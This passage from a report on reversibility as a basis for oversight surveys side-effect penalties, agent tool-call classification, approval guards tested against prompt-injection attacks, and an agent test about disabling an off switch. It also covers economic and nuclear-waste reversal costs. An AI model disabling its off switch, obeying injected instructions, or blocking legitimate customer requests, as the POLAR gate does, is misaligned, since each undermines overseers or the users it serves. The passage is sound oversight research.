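| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

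The choice of baseline and the treatment of gains explain most of the failures. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and treated gains the same way as the full version of AUP.

These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The agents with a penalty in the table had a perfect model of their world. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β for each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences. The agent had no access to that measure, but the researchers did, and an overseer of a five-year plan has no comparable measure for choosing β.

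*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent is rewarded for creating or removing patterns of cells, and fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on the reward. Side effects are the difference between the green cells at the end and those that would have been there without the agent. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

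Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. These are the average results for removing patterns over 100 levels, as fractions of the maximum possible.

| Level type | Penalty per cell | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Static | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
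| Static | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In static levels, the penalty improved safety somewhat but reduced performance. In levels with spawners, even the smaller penalty increased yellow side effects tenfold, because the agent destroyed new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state, as in the sushi problem but on a larger scale. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

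AUP did better in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), which used a single auxiliary goal that a neural network produced from observations of random play. In levels with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. The reduction in side effects varied by task. In the easier static levels, they fell to about 28% when the agent was creating patterns but only to about 75% when it was removing them. In static levels with more green cells, they fell to 63%, and the agent also earned less reward.

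The researchers tested these agents on the agents' own training levels, and side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels. Raising the penalty far enough made the agent stop moving. AUP also constrains what the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

### Practising the return

An overseer can also find out whether a step is reversible by having someone try to reverse it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots this way. Each robot learned two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy attempted the task, and the reset policy tried to return everything to the starting conditions. Before the robot took a forward action, the algorithm checked the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover:

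allow the action only if Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the robot can get back to its starting point. When this estimate was too low, the reset policy took over. As that policy improved, the robot could safely go further. If several reset attempts failed, the robot signaled for a "hard reset", which in a real laboratory means a person putting everything back by hand.

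In a small gridworld, raising the threshold Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. A robot arm that pushed a puck eventually matched one trained in the standard way, with half as many hard resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended up with a higher reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. They also treat all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Both limits are serious for plans that an operator carries out only once. The idea still carries over quite well to the electricity plan. Engineers could practise switching one substation back to the old software before installing the new software at ten more, and the overseer could halt the expansion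 if they couldn't switch it back. A successful rehearsal is better evidence than a proposer's assurance, though it applies only to that substation at that time.

### Learning which changes rarely reverse

Rehearsals are expensive, and baselines require someone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, tried to do without both by learning from ordinary sequences of events. They trained a neural network to give each state a number, h, that tends to increase as time passes:

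h = the function that maximises (average increase in h per step) + λ × (a term that keeps h from growing without limit)

The directed reachability of state s′ from state s is then h(s′) − h(s). It should average zero for changes that happen equally often in both directions, and be positive for changes that rarely reverse. The agent pays a penalty only for positive values:

penalised reward = task reward − β × max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

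In a grid containing vases, h stayed level while the agent walked around and jumped each time it broke one. The jumps were similar in size, so the total was roughly proportional to the number of broken vases. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box was pushed against a wall.

The result depends on whose behaviour supplies the data. Rahaman and colleagues used random actions because an expert in repairing pottery would produce sequences in which broken vases become whole. Records of past software migrations could similarly mislead an overseer if they came only from operators with unusually skilled engineers. The method can also mistake the passage of time for irreversible change. When the researchers added a clock to the agent's observations, h partly followed the clock and every step looked slightly irreversible. Two states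 can also have the same h with no way to get from one to the other, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a change is reversible.

### Obstacles to using the measures on real plans

All of these experiments took place in games or simulations, where researchers could run thousands of trials. An overseer would first need a model of the world that includes the ways to return to earlier states. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. Describing the electricity operator with 20 yes-or-no facts gives about a million possible states and more than a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. AUP needs estimates only for its auxiliary goals, but each estimate still requires predicting what the operator could achieve after the change.

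The overseer must also decide how much each state matters. If every state gets equal weight, the score depends on how finely someone has divided up the world. In the four-state example, moving to D scores 0.75. If a more detailed description splits D into seven states that are all reachable from one another, the same move loses only three states of ten and scores 0.3. A proposer could therefore make a plan look more reversible by describing its destination in more detail. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the weights from human feedback, which brings back some of the judgement that the measure was supposed to replace.

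The size of a change alone is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects, such as changes in the weather, so an agent that tries to avoid every difference from the baseline may do nothing.

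A penalty can miss an action's delayed effects if it compares outcomes only one step ahead. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. When disabling it at the first step was compared only with waiting one step, the penalty was 1, because the agent could still have disabled the switch at the second. Compared with being shut down, the penalty would have been 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used. Turner and colleagues therefore simulated the next several steps, assuming that the agent did nothing more. Lindner and colleagues object that this makes some sensible actions look reckless, because a simulated jump leaves out anything the agent would do to land safely. For the electricity plan, the simulation would have to run for years and include the maintenance and training that the operator intends to do.

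Finally, someone has to choose β or λ. Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual method, starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful, can jump from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. They suggest using a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask its designer for feedback. An overseer could do something similar without calculating a score. For the electricity plan, the proposer would list a few states the operator may want to return to or move on to, such as running the old software with trained staff, or changing to another supplier. The overseer would then examine any step that puts one of them out of reach. A simpler version of this check, for an AI agent that uses software tools, is to sort its actions by whether anyone can undo them. Either way, the overseer can still lose an option that nobody thought to list.

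## Classifying an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An AI agent carries out a plan through individual tool calls, such as editing a file, running a database command or sending a message. Overseers usually control these calls with permissions, but an agent can have permission to do something that nobody could undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how far someone could recover from them.

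| Class | Name | What it covers | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
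| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R1 depends on restoration, which means returning the affected state to exactly what it was before the step. Restoration requires that someone saved the earlier state in full, that the agent already has the authority to write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that records every old value meets the first requirement, but the action isn't R1 if only an administrator can write those values back.

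R2 depends on compensation, a further action that uses bounded resources to reach an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state. For example, an agent can compensate for creating a table in SQLite, a common database program, by deleting it. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite keeps an empty internal table afterwards, a difference most users would accept.

In the hypothetical electricity plan, reading maintenance records would be R0, and editing a private configuration file after saving a copy could be R1. Ordering equipment that the operator can cancel for a known fee would be R2. Removing an engineer's access to the old software would be R3, and sending a map of the network to an outside company would be R4. The overseer could approve the R0 and R1 actions as a group and spend most of the six weeks on the others.

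The classes don't measure severity. A compensable action can do a lot of harm before anyone compensates for it, so an overseer still needs separate limits on actions such as payments. The classes also assume that each tool call works as requested, so they don't account for malfunctioning tools.

### Assigning a class

A call with several effects is classed by the one that is hardest to recover from. Calls the classifier doesn't recognise go into R4. Some tools need more detailed rules because their effects depend on what the agent asks them to do. For instance, previewing a change to a file is R0, but making the change isn't. These rules are easy to get wrong. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend lowering a call's class only when it matches a narrowly defined form that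 someone has identified as safe, not whenever it lacks an obviously dangerous word.

An operator can also lower an action's class by adding protection. An edit to a private file can become R1 if the operator has software save a copy of the file before each edit. The software must confirm that it has saved the copy before the agent acts, and if saving fails, the original class still applies. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure, because people will still know what they have read.

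Disclosure is hard to define, however. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. If a change merely triggers a notification, they classify only the change. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible notification might choose a higher class.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By their count, 57% of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible, and only about a quarter are restorable or compensable. They made these draft judgements with AI assistance, and they counted each tool once, however often agents use it.

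Many tools come with labels that show whether they only read data, whether they can destroy anything, and whether they deal with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their five classes and compared the two classifications for 481 tools. They differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. Some of the differences were unavoidable, because the tools' labels can't express compensation and so never translate to R2.

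The differences matter most where they change whether the agent has to ask. If the agent must ask before any action in R2 or above, the two sets of labels disagree about 61 tools. Under the tools' own labels, the agent could use 20 of these without asking, including 14 that Waghmare and Sufi consider irreversible. It would have to ask before using the other 41, which is unnecessary if the draft classes are right.

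That assumption is doubtful. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. He agreed with the draft class for 75, chose a higher one for 67 and a lower one for six. His review was far from independent, since he is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong: it rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool has an option that writes the results to a file.

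Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 draft R0 labels and 30 of the 34 draft R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 draft R1 labels. Of the other 30, he moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. An overseer should therefore be particularly careful with a claim that an agent can restore something exactly, since such a claim also lets the agent change things without asking first.

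### Replaying old runs

The classes are useful only if they stop harmful actions without constantly interrupting people. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked out when different rules would have made the agent ask for approval. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent would read.

The main rule tested, called the session guard, requires approval for any action in R2 or above. It also tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard classifies any call that could send data outside as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. The table compares the session guard with simpler rules.

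| Rule | Attack actions covered, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard covered all 29 attack actions and produced only nine more prompts than the rule about changing data. But Waghmare and Sufi selected those 29 actions from 47 runs in which the attack reached its goal, leaving out 18 runs because they couldn't link the result to a particular action. The guard's advantage also depended entirely on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out. Without that assumption, it covered 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule.

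Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of interruptions either. When there was no attack, the session guard issued about 1.6 approval requests per run. Of the 770 such runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. The replay can't show whether live supervisors would have refused the harmful actions.

Saving copies of files hardly helped. It made 15 file changes restorable, so the agent no longer had to ask about them. Fourteen of those changes were in runs that contained an attack, although the attack may not have caused them. An overseer who stops checking an action because there is a backup may also lose a chance to notice that something else is wrong.

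### Testing whether undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the promised recoveries worked. In the simplest experiment, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes a colleague then edited it too. The researchers tried three ways to undo the agent's edit: restoring the whole file from a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file after the agent, and using a three-way merge. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and is meant to remove only the agent's changes. They ran each combination on four versions of the file.

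| What the colleague did | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

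Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edits in all eight tests that had any. By the usual standard for a backup, these restores succeeded because the file matched the saved copy. The starting-state baseline for side effects has the same flaw, since it also measures success by a match to an earlier state. Merging worked better when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve conflicting edits to the same line.

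The researchers found similar problems with Git, a program that software developers use to record versions of their work. Each recorded version is called a commit, and Git has a documented command, called a soft reset, for undoing the latest one. The command worked for an ordinary commit, but if the developer was in the middle of merging two lines of work, it brought back the files and lost the information about the pending merge. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

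Undoing the creation of a database table could also destroy data. In one test, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the researchers then deleted the table. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, but the new row was gone. In another test, they tried SQLite's rollback command after the agent had changed some values. The command had no effect because the agent's tool had already committed the change. Writing the old values back worked if someone had saved them, and a check could prevent this from overwriting a later change to the same row.

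Recovery sometimes depends on software that the agent doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into a web page, closed the tab and tried to reopen it. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a rich text editor. Closing a tab is therefore in R1 on one computer and possibly in a much higher class on another.

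The researchers chose these small tests, which used made-up data, to probe particular claims. The tests don't show how often recovery fails in real use, and the people and agents in them took turns instead of working at the same time. But they do show that an overseer shouldn't assume an action is reversible just because an undo command exists. Someone has to run the command under realistic conditions and check that it removes the agent's change and keeps later work.

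In the electricity plan, engineers should therefore rehearse the return to the old software at one substation after they have used the new software for a few weeks and changed its settings, rather than straight after installing it. Otherwise the rehearsal could succeed even though a real return would erase weeks of their work.

### Other ways to check an action in advance

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that uses a simpler classification. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user first edits and accepts the agent's plan, and an "action guard" then checks each action as the agent carries the plan out. The guard asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and allows those that never are, such as scrolling down a page.

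Clicking a button belongs in the middle group, because a click might open a menu or buy a plane ticket. A language model decides whether to ask the user about these actions. This handles unfamiliar websites better than a fixed list of tools could, but the user has to trust the model's judgement in the cases where it is hardest to tell from the type of action whether it can be undone. A developer who wrongly labels an action as never irreversible removes the only check on it. The guard doesn't have to identify how to recover from an action, so the user has no undo procedure to test.

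Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a more demanding approach. Their program looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse whatever the agent is about to do, and blocks the agent if it can't find a good enough one. A person first has to write down how the effects of each tool can be reversed, using five categories:

- An exact inverse exists.
- The action is reversible as long as some condition holds.
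- Another action can compensate for it, with some loss.
- The action permanently uses something up.
- The action has an effect outside the system.

Each step in the recovery gets a score φ (phi) between 0 and 1. Exact and conditional inverses score close to 1 if the person who wrote the entry is confident in it. Compensation scores less, depending on what is lost. Actions in the last two categories always score 0. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

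φ(sequence) = the smallest φ of any step in it

The program scores a recovery by its lowest-scoring step and blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, a recovery whose steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 gets 0.81 and passes, but adding a step that scores 0 lowers the whole recovery to 0. This is stricter than taking an average, which could stay high despite one irreversible step if there were many harmless ones. But ten steps that each score 0.81 also get 0.81, so the rule ignores how small losses add up.

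Kang and colleagues tested the program with six AI models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The table shows the average task score, out of 1, for the airline and the shop.

| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no gate | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| llama-3.1-8b | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
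| nemotron-9b | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| gemini-flash-lite | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

POLAR improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, it helped the four weaker models and made the two stronger ones worse. At the shop, it often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which have effects outside the system. Customers can ask for exactly these actions, so the agent may have failed its task because POLAR blocked them. An overseer who refuses everything irreversible could run into the same problem on a larger scale.

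Even the gains at the airline may have nothing to do with reversibility. In a separate test with qwen3-8B, the researchers removed every category except exact inverses. None of the airline's tools had an exact inverse, so the program blocked nearly every action that would change anything. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, a difference well within the margin of error. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any benefit over simply refusing. They also measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm. The program never ran the recoveries it found, so the problems with Git and SQLite could affect them too.

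### When a saved copy is not enough

Another option is to save a system's state before every risky action and restore it if something goes wrong. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) includes this in a broader security design for agents. Restoring a saved state is a good defence against damage that stays inside the system. With a second copy elsewhere, deleting the experiment mentioned earlier would have been only an inconvenience.

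Restoring a saved copy of a system can't reverse effects outside it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that going back to an earlier version of a software project doesn't withdraw a message the agent has already sent. The same limit applies to physical goods. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an agent that ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Restoring the machine's earlier stock records would have listed the console as in stock, but someone would still have had to ask for it back.

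An agent that returns to an earlier state may also repeat an action because it doesn't remember taking it. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repetitions. An overseer who relies on saved copies should ask for a record like this, particularly if the agent can make payments.

Developers publish little about how to recover from an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, and found clear information about the agent's use of tools in 40 and about monitoring in 37. Only two clearly described how to recover from an action. Developers may have unpublished recovery procedures, but an overseer can't count on a procedure without seeing it.

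### Reversibility in official guidance and law

Some official bodies now recommend using reversibility to decide when people should review an agent's actions. In May 2026, Singapore convened researchers, AI companies and government institutes to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the group also drew up ten principles for managing agents. Since people can't approve every step of a long task, the principles call for human decisions at set points, which depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. Under the principles, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, and whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for reversing its effects there.

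The principles also allow an operator to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is easier to justify for reversible actions, because the operator can learn from mistakes and tighten the requirements again. Editing a thousand files without trouble is little evidence of how an agent would handle its first large payment.

The European Union's AI Act instead uses reversibility to help decide which uses of AI need stricter rules. *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the European Commission add a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems if it is in an area the list already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One factor in assessing that risk is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. According to Securiti's *Article 7*, a software company's summary, outcomes that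 affect a person's health or safety don't count as easily reversible, so a company couldn't argue that an injury was reversible because it had paid the victim.

The EU AI Act doesn't give overseers a rule for individual actions. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended use or the product it belongs to, so an agent that deletes a company's records isn't high-risk for that reason alone. The high-risk duties won't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing product safety law.

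Nevertheless, looking at the outcome of a use, as the Act does, can reveal something that a list of actions leaves out. No single tool call in the electricity plan would make engineers forget the old software or lead its supplier to stop supporting it. An overseer could classify every call correctly, find that most are restorable, and still approve a change that would be extremely expensive to undo five years later.

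## Estimating the cost of reversing large and long-lived commitments

Undoing the electricity plan after five years would mean recovering money, equipment, skills and supplier support, which cannot be restored from a saved copy like a computer file. The overseer therefore has to estimate the cost of recovering them at several possible reversal dates.

### Effects that fade and effects that someone has to reverse

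Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel, in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), define reversibility as a number:

reversibility of leaving A for B = 1 ÷ (direct cost of returning to A)

If reversibility is the inverse of the direct cost of reversing a decision, a decision that costs 2 million to reverse is half as reversible as one that costs 1 million. If nobody can reverse a decision, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers only the work of restoring the earlier state. For a developed area of Sequoia National Park, it would include demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the loss of taxes that the displaced businesses used to pay. An overseer should still record such losses, because the people who would bear them have a reason to oppose the reversal.

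Some effects fade by themselves. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* gives the example of a campaign that interests politicians in an issue and later looks like a mistake. If the campaigners stop, other priorities may push the issue aside. Even if interest stays high, it might have grown without the campaign, so the campaign's contribution shrinks over time. The post's author, Michael Aird, expects this fading to matter more than active attempts at reversal, because the attempts he could think of would either achieve little or involve something objectionable, such as misleading people.

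Buildings and contracts rarely fade like this. In the electricity plan, fading makes reversal harder for the overseer, because the new software stays until someone removes it, while the engineers gradually forget the old software. It therefore helps to ask what would happen to each effect if everyone stopped working on the plan.

### Why invested money is hard to get back

A sunk cost is money an investor can't recover after spending it. Pindyck assumes the whole cost of his widget factory is sunk, but he also explains why real investments are often partly sunk. Some assets are useful in only one industry. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steel companies won't pay much for the plant. Other assets, such as advertising, are useful to only one firm.

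Office equipment, cars and computers have many possible buyers, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Buyers can't tell whether the seller is getting rid of a bad one, so they offer less, which economists call the lemons problem. Regulation can also prevent a sale, as when a government stops investors from moving their money. Hiring decisions are expensive to reverse because of the costs of hiring, training and dismissing workers.

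The steel example should worry overseers, because whatever makes a plan fail may also reduce the resale value of its assets. If the new control software performed badly in storms, other electricity operators would hear about it and be less willing to buy the equipment that runs the software.

In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Ramey and Shapiro measured how much value equipment loses on resale. They studied three aerospace plants in southern California that stopped operating in the 1990s, after US defence spending fell at the end of the Cold War. They recorded the price and buyer of more than 20,000 lots, which sold for $18.7 million in total. For 127 of the more valuable items, all from one plant, they also knew the original price. After adjusting for inflation and age, they found that these items sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

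Leaving out a small constant and an adjustment for rebuilt machines, their formula is

resale price = (1 − d) × (cost of a new one) × e^(−0.090a + 0.0013a²)

where a is the item's age in years and d is the discount for that type of equipment, on top of the effect of age. The discount was 42% for forklifts and 63% for machine tools. It was 84% for profilers, which are enormous machines for cutting parts of wings and fuselages and have few uses outside aerospace. Ramey and Shapiro mention a newspaper report of one profiler that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500.

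A machine tool that costs 100 new would sell for 37 immediately after purchase, so a buyer who changed course then would lose 63. After ten years, age would have reduced the tool's value to 46, but it would sell for only 17, a loss of 29. The loss from giving up equipment therefore shrinks over time, because less of its useful life remains to be wasted. If a plan as a whole becomes more expensive to reverse, the increase must come from something other than the equipment.

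The plant's equipment sold for more when there was time to find suitable buyers. Other aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment. They bought two-thirds of the equipment by value in the private sales, which lasted four months, but only 10% in the public auctions at the three plants. Closing down was also slow. The company decided to close this plant about 13 months before the sales began, after output had fallen by about 75%. During an earlier slump, one of the plants had operated at very low output for almost a decade without selling its equipment.

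These discounts may not apply elsewhere. The aerospace industry was shrinking, which lowered prices, but an auction expert rated its equipment 10 out of 10 for ease of sale to other industries, compared with 2 for the steel industry's. A similar calculation for used airliners in a growing market showed no significant discount beyond the effect of age.

*Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2022) covered many more industries. A US company that reorganises under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code must report what its assets would be worth if it closed and sold them, typically over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers usually supply the estimates. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these reports and compared the estimates with the assets' book value, which is their original cost minus depreciation.

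In the average industry, selling property, plant and equipment would recover 35% of its book value. The estimate was 62% for transportation services, 50% for electricity and gas, 24% for communications and 19% for restaurants. Companies would recover less on assets that were hard to move, customised or quick to wear out, and these three characteristics explained nearly 40% of the variation between industries. A company might understate its assets' sale value to justify reorganising, but the estimates were similar to auction results where Kermani and Ma could compare them.

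Their figures for intangible assets, such as software and patents, are less reliable. They reported an average recovery of 25%, but *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) found that the sale values could include intangibles that companies had developed themselves, while the book values mostly covered those they had bought. When Payne-Mann and Sloan added estimates of the missing investment, the average fell below 3%. Those estimates are rough, partly because they treat a fixed 30% of selling and administrative expenses as investment. Still, the electricity overseer should assume that the operator will recover almost none of what it spends on configuring software and retraining staff.

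### What a resale price leaves out

The electricity operator could recover some money by selling the new equipment, but it would still lack a working control room. The overseer therefore needs a second estimate, of the cost of rebuilding whatever the plan replaced, and can't get it from studies of resale prices.

Kermani and Ma's estimates also leave out the value of people who know how to work together, because they assume that a company sells its assets separately, without its staff or organisation. Even in Chapter 11, the median company's operating business was worth about twice as much as its assets would fetch. An operator that dissolves an experienced control-room team loses similar value, and may not recover it by rehiring the same people.

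Other losses fall on people who had no part in the decision. Ramey and Shapiro cite a study of Californian aerospace workers who lost or left their jobs. Even those who had work in the state in every later quarter earned 4–5% less on average than before, and one in four of them earned at least 15% less. Other organisations may also come to depend on a change, as Naiff and Goel warned. For example, a solar farm might buy equipment that can communicate only with the new control software.

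Lost trust is even harder to price. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that it is easier to destroy a good reputation than to build one. If the new software caused a long blackout, switching back might fix the technical problem, but customers might still distrust the operator for years. Any figure for this loss would be a guess, so the overseer should describe it in words beside the total.

A routine decision could also leave the operator unable to return to the old software. Schubert and Garfinkel argue that if an organisation keeps getting chances to take a step that is hard to reverse, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum, it will almost certainly take it eventually. If there is a 10% chance each year that a manager looking for savings cancels the licence for the old software, the chance of cancellation within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

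A buyer can reduce some of these costs in advance. Staff at a car assembly plant told Ramey and Shapiro that the plant had paid 10–15% extra for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. Ramey and Shapiro expect even flexible equipment to lose some value when its owner has to use that flexibility.

### Nuclear waste that people can still retrieve

Geological disposal, the burial of nuclear waste deep underground, is probably the fullest real example of reversibility as a condition for approving a plan. The waste remains dangerous for so long that nobody who approves a repository will live to see the outcome.

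The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency studied the question with 15 countries. Its report, *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), distinguishes reversibility, the ability to undo decisions, from retrievability, the ability to take the waste out again, and sets out a scale of six stages.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What has changed since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
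| 1 | In storage | – |
| 2 | In an underground disposal cell | Workers have put the packages in place |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Workers have filled or sealed the cell |
| 4 | In a sealed zone | Workers have filled or sealed the access galleries |
| 5 | In a closed repository | The operator has closed the whole site |
| 6 | In the repository in the distant future | The packages are slowly degrading |

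At each stage, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive, and safety depends less on people looking after the site and more on the rock and the seals. The scale links the rising cost to specific events, which is often easier than predicting dates, but it doesn't give prices. For the electricity plan, the corresponding events might be switching off the old software, removing its equipment, losing the last engineer who knows it, and the supplier ending support.

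The OECD NEA says the effort of retrieving waste should be reasonable if a later society decides it is necessary, but doesn't expect retrieval to be cheap or easy. Designers can help by choosing durable containers, using filling material that is easier to remove, or leaving galleries open for longer. An estimate that covered only the digging would still be much too low, because retrieving more than a few packages would also require new authorisation, radiation protection for workers, and possibly new facilities for the waste.

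French law requires reversibility for Cigéo, a repository that the national waste agency, Andra, wants to build on the border between the Meuse and Haute-Marne departments. For at least a hundred years, later generations must be able to continue with the repository or reconsider earlier choices. The national commission for public debate, CNDP (2026), also quotes a provision for Parliament to vote, after a pilot phase, on changing the conditions for reversibility.

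The project is still at an early stage. Andra applied for permission to create the repository in January 2023. The nuclear safety authority gave its opinion in November 2025 and then declared the application complete in a letter (ASNR, 2026), so the public inquiry can begin. Andra expected the inquiry in autumn 2026 (CNDP, 2025). The Autorité environnementale, which reviews environmental assessments, gives 2028 as the expected year for the decree authorising the repository. Assemblée nationale proceedings put partial commissioning at around 2050.

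ANCCLI (2026), the national association of local nuclear information committees, describes five points at which people could review the project's reversibility:

- around 2028
- after the first phase of construction, before trials with non-radioactive packages
- when the first radioactive packages go underground
- after five years of disposal, before the bill on whether and how to continue
- after 15 years of disposal

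If the first radioactive packages go underground in 2050, Parliament won't vote on continuing until about 2055. By then, France will have spent decades on deep burial and may have nowhere else ready to put the waste. The CNDP reports public support for using the pilot phase to study variants of deep burial and solutions that could complement it. Without that work, Parliament could lack a practical way to change course even if it has the legal right to.

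Keeping a repository open also carries risks. People have to monitor and guard it, and if a later society were unable or unwilling to do so, the waste would probably be less safe than in a sealed repository. CoRWM, the committee that advises the UK government on radioactive waste, recommends moving to disposal as soon as practicable while maintaining public confidence. It defines disposal as burial with no intention of retrieving the waste after closure. The OECD NEA reports that provisions for retrieval must not endanger long-term safety, and it found no country that required retrievability after closure as a basic safety feature.

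The electricity operator would face a smaller version of this problem. If it kept the old software ready for use, it would have to keep installing security updates, and attackers would have a second system to target. The overseer should count these as drawbacks of keeping the change reversible.

### An estimating sheet

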